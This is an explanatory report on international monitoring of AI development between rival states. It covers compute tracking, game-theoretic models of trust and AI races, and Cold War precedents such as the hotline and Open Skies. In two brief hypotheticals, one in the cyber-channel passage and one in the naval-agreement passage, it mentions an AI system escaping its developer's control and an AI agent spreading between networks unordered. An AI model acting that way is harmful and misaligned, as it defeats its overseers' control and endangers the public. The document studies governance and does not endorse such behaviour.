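# International Monitoring of AI Development: Sharing Information on What States and Companies Do

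## What international monitoring of AI development means

International monitoring of AI development is the regular collection and sharing of information about what states and companies do when they build and run advanced AI. Its advocates have in mind a government that learns a company on its territory is about to build a system the company may not be able to control. The government could order a six-month delay, but whether that is wise depends on what developers in a rival state are doing. If they are holding back too, the government loses little by waiting. If they are pressing ahead, the delay may give them a lead with military value. The government does not know which is the case. Officials who assume the worst will probably let the risky project go on, and officials in the rival state, who face the same uncertainty, are likely to do the same.

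Monitoring in this sense requires no treaty. Two states could tell each other every year how many AI chips their largest data centres hold, without limiting the number. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps such as advance notice or a hotline, from traditional arms control because they reduce risk "through transparency and cooperation rather than agreed limits and reductions". The *monitor* is the body that collects, checks and passes on the information. It may be a national agency, a joint office or an international organisation. The *monitored party* is the state or company it observes, and a *declaration* is that party's own report of its chips, sites or practices.

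### How developers build AI, and who supplies them

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model consists mostly of *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers find these numbers through a *training run*, a computation in which thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months and gradually adjust the weights to improve the outputs. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. Running the finished model to produce answers or do work is called *inference*, and it uses the same kind of chips. A big training run needs a site that is hard to hide, but the resulting weights fit on a few disk drives, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model somewhere else.

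*Compute* is the amount of calculation that training or inference uses, counted in operations (FLOP). For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. The board regards compute as one of the most promising things to check because inspectors can count and locate physical chips, whereas people can copy data and algorithms at will.

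Several kinds of organisation contribute to a single AI model. Firms such as Nvidia design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, by the board's figure. Cloud providers own many of the data centres and rent them out, so a developer can train a model on chips it does not own, in a country where it has no office. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind write the software and hold the weights. States regulate, subsidise and buy from all of these, and some run their own military projects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* draws on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's contrast between AI and nuclear weapons, whose development governments led. A state that promises to report on its AI sector may therefore first have to find out what its own companies are doing.

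### Verification, enforcement, scientific assessment and espionage

One scheme in the UN board's brief shows how monitoring differs from verification and enforcement. A developer notifies its government, or an international body, before it trains a highly capable model. Keeping a continuously updated register of these notices, open to other states, is monitoring. A cloud provider checks the notice before it grants the developer large-scale compute. That check is *verification*, the use of monitoring evidence to judge whether someone has kept to a stated claim or an agreed rule. Turning away a developer that filed no notice is enforcement. Some jurisdictions already enforce AI rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for fines on parties that do not comply.

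States can accept monitoring of AI development and still refuse a prohibition, and drafters of AI agreements treat the two separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a compute threshold. Three of those four set two thresholds. Above the lower one, a developer needs a licence or comes under monitoring, and above the higher one, the activity is forbidden. Two proposals set these thresholds at 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP of training compute, and the third sets them at 10^22 and 10^24, so in all three, oversight would begin at a hundredth of the prohibited level.

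Scientific assessment examines what AI in general can do, how fast it is changing, and what dangers it carries. The standard example is the State of the Science report that 28 nations agreed to commission at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats this work as a separate function from collective security. The separation is sensible because a panel of scientists can write a good report on AI risk from published research, without knowing where any data centre is.

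Espionage does concern particular rivals, but the collector works in secret, without consent, and does not share the findings. The most prominent recent AI case is disputed. According to a page from Fudan University, a White House memorandum issued before the US–China summit of May 2026 alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mostly from China, to distil American models. To distil a model is to train a smaller one on its output. China's embassy in Washington rejected "the baseless allegations", according to *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*. If the campaigns took place, their purpose was to acquire the technology, and neither side would have learned more about whether the other was behaving cautiously. Spying and monitoring can overlap, though. States use their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as *national technical means*, without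 the other side's permission, and a monitor may well draw on the findings.

### How the idea arose

The early case for monitoring AI was domestic. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that technical progress kept surprising governments because they learned about it from occasional meetings of experts, which were too slow and haphazard for the field. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as carrying out such measurement over time. Their example was face recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades showed that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and in 2019 a US standards agency tested more than a hundred systems and found large disparities. Both were periodic audits, and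 Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results to show how systems were changing as well as how they performed at a given time.

Two of the proposal's listed uses are international. Governments could compare the strength of different countries' AI sectors, and they could watch where developers were using large amounts of compute, as an early warning of who was about to produce a highly capable system. But governments would learn only what an ordinary customer could about commercial products, with no privileged access to companies' internal property. Some security-related work would be an exception, drawing on classified data or confidential exchanges with industry. A government that followed the general rule would still see little of the unreleased models and ongoing training runs that most worry a rival.

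The international version followed two years later, in spring 2023, when three cofounders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for "superintelligence efforts", like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. That July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out eight functions that international bodies might perform, including "monitor compliance", and matched each to the problems it could address. Only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips received an unqualified yes for managing geopolitical risk. The paper listed no existing international effort that monitored compliance.

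They also described how far monitoring might go. In the least intrusive schemes, states report on themselves, as they do on emissions under the Paris Agreement. Bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization go further and examine whether countries have adopted the right rules, and sometimes whether they apply them. In the most intrusive schemes, an agency would detect and inspect large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that more intrusive schemes are harder to agree on, and they expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult". By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single world body had faded, and it expected several overlapping institutions instead. Even so, new proposals have continued to appear, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI,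 an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national regimes.

In the 2023 paper, monitoring served standards or agreements that states had already adopted. More recent proposals start with sharing information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China begin monitoring AI developments and sharing their findings early, partly so that neither misreads rapid progress as a sign of imminent aggression. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on the capabilities of internal models. It argues that these exchanges would prepare for later verification and help each state judge whether its rival is approaching catastrophically dangerous AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)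 treats it as an open question whether states would accept as much monitoring as an agreement to restrict superintelligence would need.

### Conduct, capability and intentions

A government can be in the dark about a rival in three different ways, and monitoring helps with them very unequally.

*Conduct* is what the rival is doing, such as how many chips it runs, whether a large training run is under way, and whether its developers carried out the safety tests they promised. Monitors can observe conduct directly, at least where it leaves a physical or documentary trace. The UN board thinks outsiders could verify some of it now or in the near future, including the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, the location of chips, and compliance with safety protocols. Other conduct leaves much less evidence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve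 humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but satellite images cannot show whether a commander took part in a decision.

*Capability* is what the rival's systems can do, which a monitor mostly has to infer. Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that for language models, the compute used in development is directly related to the potential for benefit and harm, so a monitor can learn something from a chip count about what a data centre may produce. But this relation changes over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in two years and 10^24 in four, and a monitor that looked only at runs above a fixed size would miss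 more each year.

Testing the model itself gives better evidence, if the tester has access to it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores models on a common index and lists each model's developer, country and margin of error. It puts Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with a range of 152 to 158. Outsiders cannot do this for a model that the company keeps internal. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an unreleased system called Model 2, which scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8 per cent for the earlier Mythos Preview. These scores are known because Anthropic published them, in an August report that covered events up to mid-July.

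*Intentions* are what the rival wants, and above all what it would do with a decisive lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use such a lead against them if powerful AI gave it one. It concludes that this would be very hard where adversaries are already convinced that it would, and more feasible where they are uncertain. A rival's conduct is only weak evidence of its intentions. For example, a chip count can't show why a rival's data centres are half idle, since it may have chosen caution or may be waiting for a better algorithm. The monitor needs information beyond its own records to interpret such conduct.

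### What governments can learn in late 2026

As of late 2026, a government can learn a fair amount about a foreign rival's chips and large data centres, and test the models the rival releases. Without the rival's cooperation, it cannot reliably tell what a given data centre is computing, how capable unreleased models are, or whether developers follow their own safety rules.

Even the better-known part involves guesswork. On 20 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it may buy under licence, while it tried to build up its own chip industry, and that the Chinese were "probably many years behind". The orders are on record, but the lag is Bessent's opinion, and low orders are weak evidence for it, since a country short of good chips might be expected to buy more of them. The US House Select Committee on the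 CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced chips and gets around export controls through the cloud, so a count of the chips in China would understate what Chinese developers use. Washington moved in November to restrict that remote access.

Foreign testers may be losing some of their access to AI models. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to the country's most capable systems, which would remove those testers' main source of information. Even a friendly reviewer needs a company's cooperation to learn about work inside it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic risk report under review relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received a draft of an internal review and answers to more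 than two dozen questions, cooperation that a foreign ministry could not expect.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a dialogue in which the two countries would also share testing methods. Neither country would learn from accident alerts about training runs that are going well in the other.

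## When knowing what a rival is doing reduces mistrust

Information about a rival can reduce mistrust only if someone would act differently because of it. A government that intends to race no matter what its rival does will not slow down when it learns that the rival has slowed down, and a government that already trusts its rival gains little from learning how many chips the rival has. Political scientists and economists have worked out what happens between these extremes, mostly with simple games in which each side chooses either to hold back or to race. The games leave out most of what happens inside real governments, but anyone who uses them to argue for monitoring must state what each side wants, what it believes and how soon it could respond.

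### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

War is costly, so two states that agree on how a war would probably end should be able to settle on something close to that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. In one of his examples, two states must divide $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain of winning, each expects to net $80 from war and will accept no less in a settlement, so no division satisfies both. They cannot both be right, and by pooling what they know about their forces they could reach a common estimate and find a division that both prefer to fighting.

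Fearon's answer is that each side has *private information*, facts about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot observe, and has reasons to misrepresent them. Suppose state B can announce how hard it would fight before state A decides how much territory to seize. If A adjusted its plans to the announcement, B would say whatever led A to seize the least, true or not. A can work this out, so it learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war stays the same. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

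Sometimes a state cannot prove its strength without weakening its military position. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning. Japan might have won concessions by convincing Russia that it was overconfident. But the Russians had no reason to believe unsupported claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

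A state that announces a pause in its largest training runs is in B's position. It may have paused, or it may be carrying on in the hope that its rival will pause. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who faced this uncertainty about China. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too.

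In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) found the same difficulty in international agreements generally, and compared it to the market for used cars. Buyers cannot tell a sound car from a "lemon", so they offer a discounted price. Owners of sound cars refuse it, and sales that would have suited both sides never happen. Similarly, when a government makes all its decisions in secret, potential partners discount even its sincere promises. Keohane's remedy was the international *regime*, a set of shared principles, rules and procedures, often with a secretariat that gives all members unbiased information on more or less equal terms. He cited Thomas Schelling's remark about surprise attack, that "there has to be some way of authenticating certain facts". But Keohane acknowledged that governments want to know whether a partner will keep its word when circumstances turn bad, and that a regime's information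 may not be detailed enough for that.

It matters who produces the information. *Trust but Verify* (Abbott 1993) distinguished two strategies in the major arms control treaties of the previous thirty years. In *verification*, which Abbott uses more broadly than checking a particular claim, each party works to find out about the others. In *assurance*, each party gathers and provides information about itself. A state that counts its rival's data centres by satellite may settle its own doubts, but this does nothing to settle the rival's doubts about it, which also affect what the rival does next.

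### A game that turns on trust

Suppose two states must each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other faces the same ones.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

In an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, two rivals each do best if both show restraint, and each does worst if it shows restraint alone, because the other then gets ahead. Some governments might see AI this way, if they would rather develop it carefully alongside a careful rival than win a race with a system they may not control.

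Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is the better choice only if p exceeds 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 50 per cent expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If the rival has the same doubts, both race and receive 2 each, though both wanted the outcome worth 4. If credible evidence raises each side's estimate to 80 per cent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both choose restraint, even though the payoffs are the same and no one has made a threat.

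The evidence has to reach both states. If only one receives it, the other still has reason to race, so the first should be less reassured. A report shared with both avoids this problem. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) similarly finds that public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps.

Fearon doubted that this game describes a real problem. If two states both want mutual restraint and need only coordinate, they can talk, and he thought it "farfetched" that they would fail. But with the payoffs above, talk is less useful than it seems, because even a state that has decided to race has a reason to promise restraint. If its rival then restrains, it receives 3 instead of 2. A more serious difficulty is that neither state can be sure the other has these payoffs.

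The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust on that uncertainty. In his 2005 book, trust is the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A rival may be a security seeker, with payoffs like those in the table, or an expansionist, which would most like to race while the other side restrains itself. Even if every security seeker could be relied on to show restraint, a state in this game would need to be more than two-thirds sure that it faced one to restrain itself. A rival's assurances do not help the state decide, because an expansionist will also claim to be a security seeker.

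A state's actions may reduce a rival's mistrust if they involve risk or sacrifice. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A unilateral pause in AI development would be a gesture of this kind if the rival could see it, and monitoring would make it visible. Kydd's book interprets Mikhail Gorbachev's military withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s as steps that an expansionist Soviet leader would not have taken. This interpretation is persuasive, but it concerns a single case, which Kydd offered as an illustration rather than a test. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested his model in the laboratory, noted that there was little empirical work on reassurance between states.

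### When cheating pays

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which, according to E-International Relations, the temptation to defect alone exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation. Racing is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, against 4p for restraint, where p is the probability that the rival shows restraint. Restraint would be better only if p exceeded 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint gains a point by racing. Kydd argued that trust has no role in such a game because states that cooperate in it do so out of fear of punishment.

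States can punish cheating only if the game continues and each can go back to racing. Suppose each state chooses every month whether to race or hold back, and holds back until it catches the other racing, after which it races for good. Let d be the *discount factor*, the value today of a payoff of 1 next month, and let t be the number of months before the cheated state finds out and starts racing again.

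A state that never cheats receives 4 a month, worth 4/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats receives 5 a month for t months and 2 a month from then on, worth (5 − 3d^t)/(1 − d). Honest restraint is at least as good if 4 ≥ 5 − 3d^t, or

d^t ≥ 1/3.

The condition holds for a delay of up to about ten months at d = 0.9 and up to about three months at d = 0.7. A monitor that takes a year to establish what happened would be too slow in either case.

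States may discount future payoffs because they expect the race to end soon. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that someone wins and later payoffs vanish, even a perfectly patient state has a monthly discount factor, d, of 0.9, and the race lasts ten months on average. At that rate, a payoff a year away is worth only 28 per cent of its full value, which would otherwise seem very impatient for a government. A 30 per cent chance gives a d of 0.7 and an average race of a little over three months. With these payoffs, a monitor therefore has about as long to expose a cheat as the states expect the race to last.

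The time allowed also shrinks as the payoff from racing alone grows. With a payoff of 8, the limit is under four months at d = 0.9 and just over one month at d = 0.7. With a payoff of 20, the limits are just over a month and about ten days. Only part of this time is available for monitoring, because a state also needs time to resume its own development. At d = 0.9 and the original payoff of 5, a state that needs four months to reassemble its engineers and restart a training run has six months left to notice the breach, confirm it and convince ministers. A state that has dismantled its data centres may need so long to rebuild that more information would be useless.

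Papers on AI agreements set the same requirement without using algebra. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want cheating detected before the state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) says that a system that finds a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Nobody can yet express this requirement in months. Nuclear inspectors schedule inspections using *breakout time*, an estimate of how long a state would need to make enough material for one weapon, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that there is no comparably mature science for predicting AI progress.

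Racing forever after a breach is a severe rule, since a single false alarm would permanently end cooperation, but a more lenient rule would deter breaches less. The model also assumes that a breach is certain to be discovered after t months. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, dropped that assumption and found that the better the verification technology, the less often states will use it. An expensive inspection system that is rarely used might therefore be working well.

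In some contests, no detection is fast enough to prevent an attack. Fearon described two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings cannot restrain them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. Between states, he argued, no peaceful division will hold if a state's chance of winning when it attacks first exceeds its chance when it is attacked first by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of what is at stake. If those chances are 70 and 40 per cent and each side's costs are 10 per cent, the gap of 30 points exceeds the total cost of 20, and the states fight even though each knows everything about the other. Fearon thought such an extreme case unlikely, since even the leaders of July 1914 did not reason this way. He expected first-strike advantages to narrow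 the range of possible settlements more often than eliminate it.

### Races that information makes more dangerous

In the cases discussed so far, information was at worst useless, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that it can do harm. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

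The model has three versions, which differ only in what the teams know about capability:

- **No team knows any capability, including its own.** A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cost is ε/n, the added risk multiplied by the chance that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at s = μ/(en).
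- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Weak teams now gamble. With two teams and enmity of 1, a team chooses safety equal to half its capability, so a team at 0.5 accepts a 75 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, and a team at 1.5 accepts 25 per cent.
- **Every team knows every capability.** The leader's safety now depends on its lead, and equals the lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent.

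The formulas give these overall risks of disaster for two teams:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but it is no longer realistic because today's developers constantly test their own models. The practical choice is between the second column, where developers know only their own capability, and the third, where they also know their rivals'. Seeing each other's capability makes the outcome less safe for the bitter rivals in the upper row, but safer in the lower row, where enmity is milder and cutting corners matters more.

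Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed one of the model's strongest assumptions, that the highest score always wins. In their version, two states race, and the one that performs better is more likely to win but can still lose. Their parameter m, which they call *decisiveness*, measures how strongly relative performance affects the chance of winning. A state that is 0.5 ahead in performance wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 1 and more than 99 per cent when m is 10. When m is very large, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

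Knowledge of each other's capabilities now has two opposite effects. If states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard sees that it would lose even if it cut corners on safety. But they cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close, because a small gain may decide the race. Which effect is larger depends on m. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. Openness about capability should therefore help early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, but may increase the danger near the end of a close race.

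Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. Sputnik showed the United States in 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and Washington hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. Their example of the harm secrecy can do is intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories turning out missiles like sausages, the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built rapidly in response. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They suggest that credible information might have prevented the build-up, but by their own figures the United States went on to produce more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew the truth. Similarly, Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, yet the Manhattan Project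 continued to run unnecessary risks after Germany's failure had become apparent. It seems that information has to come before a programme becomes hard to stop.

These models do not support a general warning against transparency, though they are often taken as one. In both, the information is about capability, which the players cannot change. Players do not observe how much safety their rivals have chosen, and they could not respond if they did, because each chooses only once. In the games of restraint and racing, the information is about conduct, and it helps because a state can make its own behaviour depend on what the other does. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, and Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that secrecy can obstruct the trust that an agreement needs.

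In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a chip count is evidence of both. The capability updates that *The Closing Window* proposes would provide the kind of knowledge that makes a close, decisive race more dangerous. While the race is close, it seems better to start with reports that neither side has begun a training run above an agreed size, or that both have completed the safety tests they promised, because these would reveal less about who is ahead.

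### Whether a leader would accept monitoring

This assumes that both states are willing to take part. Daley says mutual warning is worth having under three conditions: both sides expect to keep developing AI, neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the cost of an emergency effort to catch up exceeds the benefit of concealment. If a large lead would bring a durable and decisive advantage, he argues, the laggard may welcome monitoring but the leader has no incentive to join. Keohane noticed a similar problem in research partnerships, where weak states have much to gain and little to contribute, and the partnership fails if strong states stay away. In the repeated game, such a leader gains enormously from racing alone, and once it has won, the laggard can no longer hurt it by racing again.

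The argument is valid, but it requires the leader to be confident that it will win and that the winning system will be safe. Suppose that a monitored agreement is worth 4 to the leader, a safe and decisive victory is worth 10, and defeat or disaster is worth 0. A leader that is certain of a safe victory will race. One that sees a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a 60 per cent chance that the winning system is safe, expects 0.6 × 0.6 × 10, or 3.6, and should prefer the agreement. These estimates are uncertain, and states interpret the same evidence differently. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to others.

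A leader may also need to know how careful the laggard is being. In one version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, and the race becomes more dangerous the more the outcome depends on the loser's safety. A leader in that position has a direct interest in the laggard's safety practices and might disclose its own in exchange. This reason to share is weaker when the laggard is far behind because, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

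The leader may also hide its progress because it fears attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms, private information and the inability to make binding commitments, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. A leader would benefit from proving that its breakthrough is still distant, but not from proving that it is close, because the rival would then know that time was running out. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a rival's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than whether it is arming. Monitoring present conduct also cannot bind a leader's behaviour after it has won, which may be what the rival fears most.

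The laggard can also gain the leader's cooperation by restraining itself. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the pact out of self-interest, and the pact gives the leader a reason to want monitoring, because it has to know that the laggard is holding back. When the rewards of pre-eminence are high, whether the pact works depends on the size of the gap between the rivals.

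An American official who shares Bessent's view of China's lag, and who believes the lead will be decisive, has little reason to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The same official might still want to inspect Chinese ones, but China would be unlikely to allow that without getting something comparable in return.

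## What notices, hotlines and inspections have done between rival states

Between 1963 and 2010, the United States entered a series of arrangements in which it and the Soviet Union, later Russia, shared some information about what their forces were doing. The governments that negotiated these arrangements expected to remain rivals. What they chose to share varied widely from one arrangement to the next, as five of them show.

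| Measure | What the parties exchanged | How much | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotline (1963)** | Written messages between leaders | Hourly test messages; about 20 real ones in the 1967 war | Exists, but the Kremlin said in November 2024 that it was not in use |
| **Incidents at Sea agreement (1972)** | Warnings of dangerous manoeuvres, reports of collisions | Yearly review by the two navies | Neither side has withdrawn |
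| **Stockholm Document (1986)** | Advance notice of exercises, short inspections | 42 days' notice; up to three inspections a year in each state | Replaced in 1990 by the Vienna Document, for which Russia stopped supplying annual data in 2023 |
| **Open Skies (1992)** | Aerial photographs | More than 1,500 flights | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; other members remain |
| **New START (2010)** | Data on missiles and warheads, inspections | 328 inspections, more than 25,000 notifications | Expired in February 2026 |

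### Messages between leaders and rules between navies

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype line. It carried only text, which gave each side time to translate and think.

The hotline's first serious test was the Six-Day War of June 1967, when American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Sixth Fleet sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were for. Soviet forces could see the planes but not their purpose, and they could then watch whether the planes did what Johnson had said. This made Fearon's problem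 of unsupported claims less severe than usual. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the fleet closer.

Leaders also bypassed the hotline. In October 1973 Leonid Brezhnev used the Soviet embassy to deliver a threat to send Soviet troops to Egypt. The United States put its forces on worldwide alert that night. The hotline was working, but the Americans did not warn Moscow first because they wanted the Soviets to discover the alert themselves and take it as a signal.

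In 2013 the United States and Russia added a channel for cyber incidents, run through the centres that already handled their missile notifications. It is probably the closest precedent for an AI incident channel. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the US presidential election. The United States had good reason to send that warning because it believed it was under attack. But an alert about an AI system that has escaped its developer's control would have to come from the state where the developer is based, and that state may prefer not to disclose the escape.

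American and Soviet ships shadowed each other at close range in the 1960s, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. To prevent such incidents, the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and stop aiming guns and missile launchers at passing ships. Each side also had to broadcast a warning three to five days before any activity that would endanger shipping, and report collisions through its naval attaché. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

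Serious incidents became less frequent, according to *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (Lynn-Jones, 1985). The agreement was severely tested in October 1973, when some 150 American and Soviet vessels crowded into the eastern Mediterranean. They avoided any serious collision, even though Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on the American carriers. But the agreement could only prevent incidents that neither side wanted. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the Soviet Union disputed the American ships' right to sail through its territorial waters. Exchanging information would not have prevented this, because each side already knew what the other was doing.

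The naval agreement did not limit weapons or reveal secrets. It lasted partly because the sailors who ran it had a professional interest in avoiding collisions, and because both navies faced similar risks. A comparable arrangement for AI would have to address a danger that engineers on both sides already want to avoid, such as an AI agent that spreads between networks without anyone ordering it to.

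### Notice of exercises, overflights and inspections

An army that wants to attack can disguise its preparations as an exercise. The Stockholm Document, adopted by 35 states in September 1986, was meant to make this harder. A state had to give 42 days' notice of any activity that involved at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite foreign observers if the number of troops reached 17,000. A state with doubts could demand an inspection. The host could not refuse, and had to let the inspectors in within 36 hours. In August 1987 an American team inspected an exercise near Minsk under this rule. Moscow had rejected foreign inspectors on its soil for decades, so accepting them also showed other states the direction of Soviet policy.

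The successor Vienna Document shows how such rules weaken. It lowered the threshold for inviting observers to 13,000 troops, and Russia declared that its Zapad exercise of 2017 would involve 12,700. Several NATO governments believed the true number was far higher. Russia also often used an exemption for exercises called without warning to the troops. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine invoked a clause that gives a member 48 hours to explain unusual military activity. Russia gave no explanation and invaded on 24 February. Its silence was useful evidence, but Western governments probably learned little from it because they had already been watching the build-up by satellite for months.

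A threshold on training compute would encourage the same behaviour, since a developer could plan a run just below it or divide one project into several. Any notification scheme for AI will need a rule for adding up related runs and some right to ask about activity outside the declared categories.

The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's whole territory with cameras that could resolve objects about 30 centimetres across. The host's crew came along, and every member could obtain the photographs. The United States flew 196 missions over Russia between 2002 and 2016, and Russia flew 71 over the United States. The United States already had better satellites, so the treaty mainly benefited members that had none. Governments could also show one another photographs from a shared flight without arguing about where they came from, which was harder with secret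 intelligence.

The Open Skies Treaty collapsed over access. Russia limited flights over its exclave of Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. The United States responded with its own restrictions and withdrew in 2020. Throughout the dispute, both governments knew what the other's bases looked like, but they lost confidence that the other side would keep to the terms, and more photographs could not restore that confidence.

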